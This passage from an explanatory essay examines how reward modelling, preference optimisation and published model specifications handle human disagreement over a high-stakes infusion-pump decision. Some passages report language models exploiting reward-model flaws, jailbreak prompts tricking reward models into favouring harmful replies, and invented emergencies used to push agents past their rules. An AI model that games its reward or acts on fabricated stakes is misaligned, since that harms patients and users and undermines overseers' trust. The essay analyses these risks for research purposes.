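- fairness;
- risk aversion;
- continuing care, or a preference for staying with current patients;
- moral desert, or giving weight to what patients deserve;
- utilitarianism.

*ALIGN* (2025) shows that a written instruction can change an AI's choice. In one scenario, a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both injured, the thief more seriously. Without the instruction, the model treats the thief first because of the injuries. When the instruction sets a high target for moral desert and the medical facts stay the same, the model treats the other person first and cites that person's greater "moral merit".

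*DecisionFlow* (2025) later tested a different way of structuring a model's decisions on military triage, using the same traits with separate instructions for high and low levels of each. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), which DARPA funded through In the Moment, tried the approach outside medicine by comparing language models with an older kind of AI on choices between insurance plans.

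A model with an adjustable target can represent people on either side of a disagreement, whereas a majority vote might always send help to the thief. For the pump example, a developer could compare an agent aligned with a clinician who rarely departs from procedure with one aligned with a clinician who readily does. The first would probably leave the pump running, and the second might stop it.

Passing the test shows that a model can recognise which choice fits a trait, but not that a real person with that trait would make the same choice. The scenarios also test one trait at a time, while people have several. Six traits with two levels each give 64 possible profiles, and in some of them the traits will favour different choices. A medic who cares about both protocol and moral desert would have to decide which matters more when a thief has the worse injuries.

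The approach also depends on people having stable traits. Since many people change their moral judgments within about a week, a profile based on one session could reflect a passing mood as well as a lasting view. Even with an accurate profile, someone must choose whose judgment the AI will follow. If two experienced medics would treat different patients first, aligning the AI with one medic means the patient the other would have chosen has to wait.

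## What training does with divided ratings

Developers usually align a model with the pooled ratings of many people rather than with one chosen decision-maker. How they pool the ratings can change which action the model learns to take.

### One divided case

Suppose ten raters judge the high-stakes pump case in which the agent has two minutes to act. Six prefer that it stop the pump, and four prefer that it leave the pump running. When they also score stopping the pump from 1 to 7, the six give it a 6 and the four give it a 1.

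| Method | Training target | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Majority vote** | "Stop" | The more popular option | The size of the minority |
| **Averaging the scores** | 4 out of 7 | The overall level | The split between 6s and 1s |
| **Soft label** | 60% "stop", 40% "leave it running" | The split | How strongly each rater feels |

Nobody gave a 4. Jafari and colleagues call such averages "arithmetic compromises".

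All three methods also discard the raters' reasons, so a model can learn the right labels without learning why people chose them. One rater may want the agent to stop the pump because the dose exceeds the hospital's limit, and another because the patient may die. They agree here but might disagree in the low-stakes version. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, 2026) compared people and language models on 500 moral judgments and found that the models often matched the majority's answer but gave different moral grounds for it.

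### From a split to a reward

Most reward models rely on the *Bradley-Terry model*, which assumes that the chance of a rater preferring one output to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. If *p* is the share of raters who prefer stopping the pump, then

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), which means that gap = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A 90:10 split gives a gap of 2.20, a 60:40 split gives 0.41, and an even split gives zero. Six of the ten answers were "stop" and four were "leave it running", so with soft labels the reward model should favour stopping the pump only slightly. Training on each answer separately pulls the gap towards the same value. A majority label treats both 90:10 and 60:40 as unanimous. No finite gap fits a unanimous vote perfectly, so the gap keeps growing until something else limits it, such as the end of training.

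Soft labels require several raters per pair, but preference datasets typically contain only one comparison of each pair, according to *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025). The reward model then has to use similar pairs to infer how raters would split. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots already in public use, describes reward models that learned from single, sometimes conflicting labels and still did well on test items where several reviewers agreed. That result does not show how the models handled items that divided reviewers.

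### How optimisation magnifies a small majority

Developers next train the AI to produce outputs with higher rewards, but they also penalise it for moving away from the model they started with. Without this penalty, the AI might drift towards strange outputs that happen to score well. A number, β, sets the strength of the penalty. For two options, the ideal balance between reward and penalty is

new odds = starting odds × exp(gap/β).

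Because the gap is the logarithm of the raters' odds, dividing it by β raises those odds to the power 1/β. A 60:40 split has odds of 1.5. If the starting model is equally likely to choose either option, β = 1 leaves the odds at 1.5, so the AI stops the pump 60% of the time, while β = 0.1 raises them to 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, so it stops the pump 98% of the time.

| Raters' split | Reward gap | AI chooses the majority option, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
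|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50:50** | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **51:49** | 0.04 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| **60:40** | 0.41 | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| **90:10** | 2.20 | 90% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this result for both reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization, and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that with no penalty, the ideal solution is always to choose the highest-scoring output. Real training only approximates these solutions, but it pushes in the same direction. When developers choose β to balance reward against drift, they also determine how much of the raters' disagreement the model preserves.

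The result also depends on the starting model. Suppose it would stop the pump in only one case out of 100. With the same 60:40 split, the trained AI would stop the pump about 37% of the time at β = 0.1 and 1.5% of the time at β = 1. A stronger penalty preserves more of the starting model's leaning, which may be unrelated to the raters' views. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the starting model is so lopsided that the trained one does not reflect minority opinion at all.

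Magnifying the majority can be reasonable. An agent that preserved a 60:40 split would stop the pump in six out of ten identical emergencies, chosen at random, and probably few people on either side would want that. Slocum and colleagues also point out that favouring the majority helps when disagreement is mostly error. In the dataset they used, raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons, and researchers attribute much of this to random noise. The penalty works the same way whether the four dissenting raters were merely inconsistent or would give the same answer every time. In the first case, following the majority would remove occasion noise, but in the second it would overrule a stable difference in values.

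Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two parts, one that keeps the AI close to the starting model and one that keeps its outputs varied. When the weight on the second part is 1 and the starting model has no preference, the AI's choices match the raters' split. In their experiments with a small language model, however, a weight between 1 and the usual value worked best, because text quality fell as variety increased.

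### Many mild preferences against a few grave objections

A comparison shows which option a rater prefers, but not how much the rater thinks is at stake. Suppose the six raters who favour stopping the pump each think it only slightly better, by 1 point, while the other four each think it a grave wrong, 5 points worse. The objections total 20 points and the support totals 6, but the comparisons still split 60:40, so the learned reward favours stopping the pump.

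In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grants less often. This saves most users a little time, but poorer students may miss information they need to afford university.

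The researchers prove that comparisons alone cannot, in general, reveal which option has the highest average value across raters. Comparisons do so reliably only under special conditions, such as when differences between raters are equally large and unrelated for every option. That condition would fail if disagreement grew with the stakes.

The same problem arises between cases. If raters split 60:40 on both the low-stakes and the high-stakes pump cases, the reward gap is 0.41 in both. Whitfill and Slocum compare avoiding an obvious spelling mistake with avoiding dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the better reply in each case, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important. When training cannot improve every reply at once, the medical improvement therefore gets no priority.

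Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would pay for the better reply and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. The extra question made the task only 6–10% longer. In one experiment, raters judged replies to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. Training on the payment figures picked the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on ordinary comparisons. In a larger experiment, both methods produced the preferred reply about equally often, but the payment method did better when cases were weighted by what people would pay (57% against 53%). It did worse on questions of style (56% against 67%), as one would expect if training had shifted toward more important cases.

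One problem with payment figures is that no one actually paid. Another is that the figures have no upper limit, like the punitive damages that jurors set in dollars, and people may use the scale differently. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divided each rater's figures by that rater's own standard deviation. This removes differences in how people use money as a scale, but it also hides any real difference in how much they care overall.

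Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous, since a small group with extreme views could then outweigh everyone else. But ignoring how strong preferences are could also mean a large loss. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) studied the worst case, assuming that each rater's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model of that rater's own values. Suppose raters pick the option they value more 99.3% of the time when two options are as far apart in value as possible. With one comparison per rater, no method can then guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average benefit. The usual methods can do much worse once developers also limit how far the AI may move from its starting model.

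### When a compromise beats the majority's choice

With more than two options, the learned ranking can differ from the one a majority would choose. Suppose the agent could also halve the pump's rate. Six raters rank stopping the pump first, halving the rate second and leaving the pump alone third. The other four fear the effects of an abrupt stop, so they rank halving the rate first, leaving the pump alone second and stopping it last.

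| Option | Wins against the other two | Average | Learned reward | AI's choice at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop the pump** | 60% and 60% | 60% | 0 | 5% |
| **Halve the rate** | 40% and 100% | 70% | 0.31 | 95% |
| **Leave it running** | 40% and 0% | 20% | −1.24 | almost 0% |

A majority prefers stopping the pump to either alternative, yet the AI learns to halve the rate. The last two columns assume that raters compare every pair equally often and that the starting model favors none of the options. The Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their average rate of winning against the others, a voting method known as the *Borda count*. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback ranks options this way whenever the reward model lacks information that affects raters' answers, such as who the raters are. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI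 Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying mathematics to Ernst Zermelo's work in the 1920s.

The result depends on which options the developer includes. Nobody's first choice is to leave the pump running, but if that option were removed, stopping the pump would beat halving the rate by 60 to 40. Adding near-copies of an existing option can also change the scores. Raters can gain by lying about their preferences. If the six had ranked halving last, stopping the pump would have had the highest average.

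Training on majority labels would lead to a different action. Halpern and colleagues explain that if developers first reduce each comparison to its majority answer, the reward model ranks options by how many comparisons they win. Stopping the pump wins both of its comparisons, so it ranks first. Reducing the ratings to majority answers looks like routine data cleaning, but it determines whether the agent stops the pump or halves its rate.

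Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours widely acceptable options over divisive ones, and note the usual criticism that it rewards blandness. In an emergency, a compromise may also be harmful. Halving the rate would still give the patient five times the usual dose if the rate was a mistake, and only half the intended dose if it was deliberate.

Direct preference optimization produces the same ranking as the Borda count when every rater ranks all the options and the starting model gives each option the same probability. But Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, prove that the trained model's probabilities can behave differently from a lottery weighted by Borda scores. For example, adding a rater who ranks an option first can make the AI less likely to choose that option.

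### Reward models tested on divided ratings

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that learns from every rater's answer should score two replies closer together when raters disagree about which is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that this does not happen with new pairs. The paper used two datasets in which three to five people had compared the same replies. In 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, raters disagreed about which reply was better and at least one of them had a strong preference.

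The reward models were about as decisive on pairs that divided raters as on pairs where raters agreed, even when the researchers trained them on all the individual answers. Using all the answers made the models less confident, but it did so even where raters agreed. On agreed pairs in one dataset, the average probability that a model gave to its favoured reply fell from 0.79 with majority labels to 0.67 with all the answers. The models had apparently become more cautious in general without learning which pairs would divide people.

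*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared soft and majority labels on four datasets with high disagreement. Soft labels produced smaller reward gaps, as expected, but not consistently better choices. On a standard test, the soft-label model was 72% accurate against the majority-label model's 76% after training on one dataset, and 79% against 78% after training on another. The difference was clearer when the researchers used the reward models to train a language model. With majority labels, the language model soon began to exploit flaws in the reward model, and the quality of its replies fell, as judged by another reward model rather than by people.

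Neither study sorted its results by stakes, but Zhang and colleagues sorted a sample of disagreements by cause. The most common cause was how long a reply should be. Only about 5% of the disagreements concerned whether the AI should comply with a request or refuse it, the category closest to a dispute about what an AI may do.

### Predicting the spread of ratings

A reward model can also predict a range of rewards for each output. Siththaranjan and colleagues built early versions for language models. Some predicted an average and a standard deviation, while others gave a probability to each of several possible rewards. The team trained these models on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, without labels showing which criterion was used for each choice.

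They then tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick an AI into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of these prompts. Predicting several possible rewards for each reply helped only when the researchers chose between replies using a prediction from near the bottom of the range, which lowered the figure to 13%. When they used the average prediction, it rose to 32%.

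Such models can also detect disagreement to some extent. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen pair that raters disagreed on as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair they agreed on. Guessing would give 50%. Ordinary reward models scored 40–49%, while the researchers' own models, which predicted a distribution, scored 58–65% and would still miss many divided cases.

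The spread is hard to learn from comparisons because different distributions can produce the same answers. Suppose two replies have average rewards of 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. Raters should then prefer the first about 76% of the time. Doubling both averages and both standard deviations gives the same 76%. Fang and colleagues solved this by adding rough labels of good, average or bad to each reply. Their reward models then became more accurate, but the labels came from other AI models, so the estimates of spread may partly reflect how those models rate replies.

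An average and a standard deviation also cannot show whether raters form two camps, like the six who gave a 6 and the four who gave a 1. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a method that can predict distributions with several peaks, and reports that it did so more often for replies with more divided human ratings.

Predicting where raters will disagree affects the AI only if training uses the prediction. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that earlier methods typically model raters' uncertainty while learning the reward, but then train the AI as if that reward were correct. The paper's own method lowers the reward for actions that raters scored inconsistently.

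### How well language models match divided opinion

If training magnifies majorities, finished language models should match human judgments less well where people are divided. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in 1,618 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For each dilemma, the researchers questioned a model as many times as there were human judgments, then compared the shares of human and model answers that called the behaviour acceptable. The shares were close when at least 90% of people agreed. When people were almost evenly split, the shares differed by about 34 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT models and 30 points for a panel of different models.

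Much of this follows from giving the same answer every time. A model that always sided with the majority would be 5 points off when 95% of people agree and 45 points off when 55% do. Russo and colleagues report that on the most divided dilemmas, even the best models often settled on a single answer, usually "acceptable". The models also cited a narrower range of values in their reasons. Their ten most common values made up 82% of all those they mentioned, compared with 35% for people. The study tested finished models, so it cannot show whether training on human preferences caused either pattern.

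No known study of this kind breaks its results down by stakes. But *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found a similar pattern in decisions about which patient should receive a transplant. Models seemed to agree with people in clear cases but differed sharply from them in contested ones. A kidney was at stake every time, so the models' poor match in contested cases probably had more to do with how divided people were than with the stakes.

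## Choosing a target for high-stakes moments

Developers have alternatives to the usual training methods for handling divided ratings. Some reduce the disagreement, and others settle what the AI should do while people still disagree. The right choice depends partly on why raters differ, because a method that removes occasion noise will not remove a lasting difference in values.

| Option | What it can remove | Main objection |
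|---|---|---|
| **More ratings, without a deadline** | Occasion noise, and the luck of who was on the panel | Stable differences remain |
| **Discussion before rating** | Differences due to overlooked facts or arguments | People may change their answers to avoid blame |
| **A fixed rule** | Differences in how people apply a standard | The people who write the rule may be just as divided |
| **The cautious action** | No disagreement, but it settles what to do | Doing nothing can kill |
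| **Escalation** | Doubts about facts or permission that a human can resolve | It takes time |
| **A target that depends on whose values apply** | Conflict between people who can each have their own target | Someone must decide whose values count |

### More ratings and more time

Adding raters makes a label depend less on who happens to be on the panel. If 55% of suitable raters favour stopping the pump, the chance of a majority against it falls from about 41% with five raters to about 16% with 101 and less than 0.1% with 1,001. The largest panel's majority label is dependable, but about 45% of the panel still objects to it.

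Developers who want to reduce occasion noise could ask each rater about the same case several times. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest study, roughly a third of the variance in a single round came from people's own inconsistency. Averaging four ratings per person, given on different days, would cut that part to a quarter, but the standard deviation between people would fall by only about 14%.

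Collecting this many ratings may be affordable for a small set of grave cases. Jafari and colleagues cite research in which about 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialised task. Rating each example twenty times would take 20,000 judgments, fewer than Whitfill and Slocum collected when they asked raters what they would pay for better replies. Each disputed label also has more influence in a small training set, which is another reason to check how much raters agree. Yet Jafari and colleagues cite a review that found most of the major papers on learning from human feedback do not report agreement between annotators in their methods.

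The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study differed in consistent directions, by as much as 1.69 points on the five-point scale. The researchers argue that a larger pool of raters would not have resolved this disagreement. Even so, more raters would show a developer whether one in three psychiatrists holds the strictest view or one in thirty.

Adding more raters also cannot supply information that all of them lack. Jafari and colleagues mention a meta-analysis in which clinicians' predictions of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance, so many clinicians could agree on a patient's risk and still be wrong.

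The evidence for giving raters more time is weak. Among the Japanese students in Hashimoto and colleagues' trolley experiment, the standard deviation on a six-point scale was about 7% lower without a time limit (1.15) than with five seconds to answer (1.24), and the students had already answered the same question once.

### Discussion before rating

After the students had given their unhurried answers, Hashimoto and colleagues put them in 36 groups of three or four to discuss the dilemma for about five minutes. Each student then answered a third time, alone. The average answer moved further towards leaving the lever alone, from 3.15 to 2.96, but the standard deviation stayed at 1.15. Discussion seems to have changed the students' opinions without bringing them closer together overall.

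Members of the same group may still have moved towards one another if different groups moved in different directions. The published figures do not show whether this happened, but it would matter to a developer because people who have persuaded one another no longer provide independent opinions. If ratings within groups of four have a correlation of 0.5, 100 raters in 25 groups give only as much information about average opinion as 40 independent raters.

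The students also filled in a questionnaire about their reasons, once after their hurried answers and again after the discussion. They were more unwilling to take responsibility for harming someone the second time. Students who scored high on this unwillingness were less likely to favour pulling the lever. Agreement with deontological statements, such as the claim that protecting a person's dignity is better, had no consistent link with their judgments. Some students may have chosen inaction to avoid blame rather than because they thought killing was always wrong.

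That makes it harder to use discussion to improve ratings of AI. A rater's wish not to be the person who stopped the pump is not a reason for the agent to leave it running. Talking in front of others may strengthen such worries, which Hashimoto and colleagues suspect are particularly strong in Japan, where a bad reputation can have serious consequences.

The experiment cannot show that discussion caused the change. Every student answered in the same order, and no comparison group answered three times without talking. The questionnaire also mentioned responsibility before the second judgment, which may have prompted students to think about it.

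A five-minute conversation that doesn't have to end in a decision is also a weak test of deliberation. Raters of the pump case could read the hospital's dosing rules, question a pharmacist and hear from both sides. Some might then realize they had overlooked the danger of stopping certain drugs abruptly. Discussion seems most likely to help with gaps like this, and a developer could test whether it does by comparing raters who discuss a case with raters who judge it again without discussion.

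### When raters remain divided

Suppose that 55% of raters favour stopping the pump and 45% favour waiting, which means leaving it running, and that further ratings and discussion would not change this split. Each rater also scores how bad each choice would be, where 0 means not bad at all and higher numbers are worse.

| | Cost of stopping | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| **The 55% who favour stopping** | 10 | 40 |
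| **The 45% who favour waiting** | 60 | 20 |
| **Average** | 32.5 | 31 |
| **Worst case** | 60 | 40 |

The average loss is 32.5 for stopping (0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 60) and 31 for waiting (0.55 × 40 + 0.45 × 20). A majority would vote to stop, but waiting has the lower average loss because the minority thinks the wrong choice would be worse by 40 points, and the majority by only 30. Waiting also has the better worst case, since the highest loss either group gives it is 40, compared with 60 for stopping.

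With these losses, stopping has the lower average loss only if more than about 57% of raters favour it. When the share is between 50% and 57%, stopping wins a majority vote but has the higher average loss, so the outcome depends on which method the developer uses. With a panel of a few dozen people, the developer could not reliably tell 55% from 60%, and so might not know that the two methods conflict.

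Averaging can also produce a recommendation that nobody wants, particularly when there are more than two options. Jafari and colleagues worry that averaging incompatible clinical philosophies will make a model's behaviour unpredictable or "therapeutically incoherent". Either of two psychiatrists' approaches might work if the chatbot followed it throughout, but a mixture could lose the advantages of both.

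A policy can still be fair when it is nobody's first choice. People who must live under one policy and cannot convince each other often accept a result that takes account of everyone's strongest objections, whereas a majority vote can ignore the same minority every time. Compromise works best when there is a real middle position. If harm begins in three hours, some raters might want the agent to act after ten minutes without a reply and others after two hours, and both groups might accept one hour. If harm begins in two minutes, waiting an hour is the same as never acting.

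### Caution when doing nothing can kill

Developers sometimes treat inaction as the safe choice when principles conflict. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told models to "default to inaction" when two of the document's highest-level principles conflict. Those principles are mostly prohibitions, so a model can usually obey all of them by doing nothing.

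The same document contains a different idea of caution. OpenAI told agents to err on the side of "minimizing expected irreversible costs" when they are unsure what the user wants. In many office tasks, both ideas lead to the same action. An agent that is unsure whether to delete a folder should leave it alone, because it can delete the folder later but may not be able to recover it.

In the pump example, they can recommend opposite actions. If the rate is an error, leaving the pump running causes the irreversible harm, whereas a nurse can restart a pump the agent has stopped. But if the dose was deliberate, the patient's blood pressure may fall before anyone restarts the pump. To work out which choice is more cautious, an agent must estimate how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do, and raters disagree about both.

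Choosing the option with the least bad worst case does not always mean waiting. If the 55% had rated the harm of waiting at 70 instead of 40, stopping would have had the less bad worst case. The method is also very sensitive to small groups. If even 1% of raters put the harm of waiting at 90, the method would favor stopping, whatever the other 99% thought.

Some arguments for inaction are better than the claim that it is neutral. Hospital staff can plan for an agent that never touches the pumps, for example by having a second clinician on call. An agent that does stop pumps will sometimes interrupt a deliberate dose, and if many hospitals use the same model, the same mistake may happen at all of them. These arguments justify inaction as a general policy because of its results over many nights, but they do not show that the agent did the right thing on a night when the patient died.

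### What it costs to ask

Asking a clinician can help with two sources of disagreement in the pump case, because the clinician may know whether the dose was deliberate and has the authority that the agent lacks. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a simpler example from the October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, in which an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user if the bank details have changed. Most bills are routine, a change of account is a clear warning sign, and paying a day late usually does little harm. The pump's rate is also a warning sign, but a late decision could be fatal.

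Suppose that asking carries a loss of 5, for interrupting someone and for the chance that they decide wrongly, plus any loss from the delay. Suppose also that all raters agree on the loss from delay, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Waiting has an average loss of 31, so on average asking is better only while the loss from delay is below 26. The table shows which option is best under each method as the loss from delay increases.

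| Cost of delay | Majority's first choice | Lowest average cost | Best worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Less than 5** | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| **5 to 26** | Stop | Ask | Ask |
| **26 to 35** | Stop | Wait | Ask |
| **More than 35** | Stop | Wait | Wait |

When delay does little harm, everyone prefers asking. The 55%, who rate the harm of stopping at 10, prefer asking as long as the harm of delay is below 5. For the 45%, who rate the harm of waiting at 20, that limit is 15. When the harm of delay is between 15 and 26, asking is nobody's first choice but has the lowest average harm. Both groups might accept it as a compromise, since each prefers it to the other group's choice.

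With three hours left, the delay might add a loss of 2, and asking would bring the total loss to 7, less than under either group's favourite alternative. With two minutes left, the delay might add a loss of 40. Asking would be worse than waiting both on average and in the worst case, and the majority would still want to stop the pump. Urgency therefore rules out asking, the option that makes most sense when people disagree, and the developer again has to choose between what the majority wants and what is best on average.

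Asking is worth even less if a reply might not come. Suppose the chance of a reply is 50%, and without one the agent leaves the pump running, with the usual average loss of 31. Asking then has an average loss of 20.5 plus any loss from the delay, so it beats waiting only if the delay adds less than 10.5. If the chance of a reply is below about 16%, asking is not worthwhile even if the delay adds nothing.

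Frequent requests for approval can also lead people to approve with less care. In 2025 OpenAI warned that repeated confirmations of trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". A clinician who has approved forty harmless actions in one night may approve the forty-first without reading it, so the harm from asking about routine matters may not appear until a later emergency.

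### Whether the costs are comparable

The averages above assume that a cost of 40 means the same to everyone. If the 45% use larger numbers than the 55% for the same degree of concern, the result could be wrong. Reducing the minority's costs by 10%, to 54 for stopping and 18 for waiting, changes the averages to 29.8 and 30.1, which reverses the recommendation.

Even if people used a scale in the same way, their judgments might not be comparable. A consequentialist may judge how bad it is to stop the pump by multiplying the chance that the patient dies by how bad the death would be. A deontologist may object to acting without permission even if it saves the patient, and may deny that anyone can weigh a broken duty against a death in the same units. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty disagree about whether such comparisons between moral theories are possible.

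Absolutists make averaging especially difficult. If one rater in a hundred rates stopping as infinitely bad, its average rating is infinitely bad, however many lives the agent could save. If another rater says the same of letting a patient die, both averages are infinite, and averaging can't be used to choose between the two. A maximum score of 100 prevents this, but then a person who thinks an act is unthinkable is counted the same as a person who merely thinks it is very bad.

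One remedy is to rescale everyone's figures so that no one gains influence by using large numbers. Whitfill and Slocum did something similar when they divided each rater's payment figures by that rater's standard deviation. If a developer rescaled each rater's two figures in the pump example, the gap between them would be the same size for everyone. The average would then always favour the option that more people preferred, which amounts to a majority vote.

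Even a vote involves a judgment about how much each person's concerns matter, because it gives a mild preference the same weight as a grave objection. Developers can therefore choose how to compare people's concerns, but they cannot avoid comparing them when they must choose an action that some people oppose.

A developer can avoid relying on comparisons that some raters may reject only when one option is better by every group's standards. Asking is such an option while the penalty for delay is below 5, which is a strong argument for asking when there is time. As the penalty rises, asking stops being every group's preference before it stops having the lowest average, and the developer then has to rely on those comparisons.

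### A target that depends on whose values apply

If people disagree because they have different values, a model could learn several targets and use the one that fits the situation. Li and colleagues found that adapting safety models to an individual's judgments improved predictions of that person's harm ratings across the models and alignment methods they tested. The military triage programme In the Moment applies this idea to decisions by aligning an AI with a particular kind of decision-maker.

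Separate targets work best when the person whose values the model follows also bears the consequences. Two users can get different answers to a question about risky sports without affecting each other. But the pump agent can take only one action, and several parties could claim that their values should determine it. The patient bears the consequences, the absent clinician is responsible for the treatment, and the hospital owns the pump and may be liable for any mistake.

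OpenAI's answer is a chain of command, which ranks the people who can give a model instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI defends this arrangement "even when some people might disagree with the result in a particular case". It argues that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society.

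The chain of command settles conflicts by who has authority rather than by which values are right, and people who disagree about values can often agree about who has authority. It also lets different hospitals choose stricter or looser policies. But OpenAI still makes moral decisions when it sets the boundaries. And the patient in the pump example, who has the most to lose, has no direct say under the chain of command, because the patient is not the developer and is probably not the user.

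### Rules that developers have published

A fixed rule makes behaviour more consistent, as triage protocols and shared rating forms do, even if people disagree about whether the rule is right. In the October 2025 document, OpenAI required agents to agree with the user on a scope of autonomy, covering what the agent may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. Agents had to stay within this scope, with "no exceptions", even if exceeding it seemed to be in the user's best interest. Since nobody has authorized the pump agent to stop the pump, this rule would require it to leave the pump running and keep asking.

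One argument for such a strict rule is that emergencies are easy to invent. OpenAI told models not to reinterpret higher-level principles in response to a message claiming, for example, that "if you don't do this, 1000s of people will die". An agent that broke its rules whenever enough lives seemed to be at stake would give attackers a reason to exaggerate the stakes. Someone who wanted to interrupt a patient's treatment could feed the pump agent a false reading. The strict rule would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from acting on a true reading.

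OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and organised it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models need good judgment for cases their instructions do not cover, but must also stay true to what people intend and accept human oversight. In the pump example, a model might judge it best to stop the pump, but accepting oversight is a reason to wait for a human.

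Several of the new passages favor oversight. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the new version with the one from August, describes a new principle at the highest level of authority. Models must accept that their judgment can be wrong, even when they are confident, and that it does not override the legitimate decisions of the people responsible for governing them. If they disagree or notice a danger, they should raise it through proper channels where these exist. For a disputed decision, this means escalating it. The principle does not fully settle the pump case, because the clinician has not made a decision for the agent to override.

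A rule about side effects applies more directly to this case. According to 日本時事新聞, a model now needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that would burden the user far more than the request implies, or harm other people beyond what social norms allow. Under this rule too, the model escalates the decision and acts cautiously if it doesn't get permission. On a plain reading, the rule restricts harm the model causes by acting but not harm it allows by waiting, so it favours the view of raters who think that difference matters.

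A passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) allows a model to help users think about what they would want on reflection, but not to treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made". This makes the target depend on the user's actual values and choices, which counts against the pump agent stopping a lethal dose on the grounds that the clinician would surely want it to. In emergencies, doctors sometimes treat unconscious patients on the assumption that they would consent. But doctors have professional authority to make that assumption, and nobody has given the pump agent that authority.

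Anthropic puts less weight on rules in its constitution for its model Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October update may have widened the gap. An approach based on character relies more on the model's judgment in new situations, which could help in an emergency that no rule covers. But the developer still has to decide whose idea of good judgment the model should learn, and raters who disagree about the pump would presumably also disagree about what a wise agent would do.

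Published principles also don't fully predict what an AI will do. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect its document, according to Newsroom America. A hospital would need to test its agent on cases like the pump before relying on either company's description.

Under the October 2026 version, an agent could also handle urgency by getting permission before an emergency happens. OpenAI moved its rule on side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override, a change that Mowshowitz regrets. A hospital could then, for example, give its agent advance permission to stop a pump if the rate is at least ten times the usual maximum, nobody has answered a page for one minute, and the drug is not on a list of those that are dangerous to interrupt.

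The people writing this permission might be split 55 to 45, as the raters were. But they would have weeks to discuss it, and could consult pharmacists, look at past errors and ask patients. Taking that time would do far less harm than delaying at night with two minutes left. They would also have the authority to decide, which would remove the objection that the agent acted without permission. Those who still thought the policy wrong would know about it beforehand and could try to change it.

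Advance permission cannot cover every drug, fault and patient. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the new version, models that follow instructions only literally fail in cases that people "did not fully anticipate". Mowshowitz complains that many of the document's new examples have obvious answers and so do not teach a model how to handle difficult ones. An example in which both acting and waiting could kill someone, and nobody answers the page, would be more useful.
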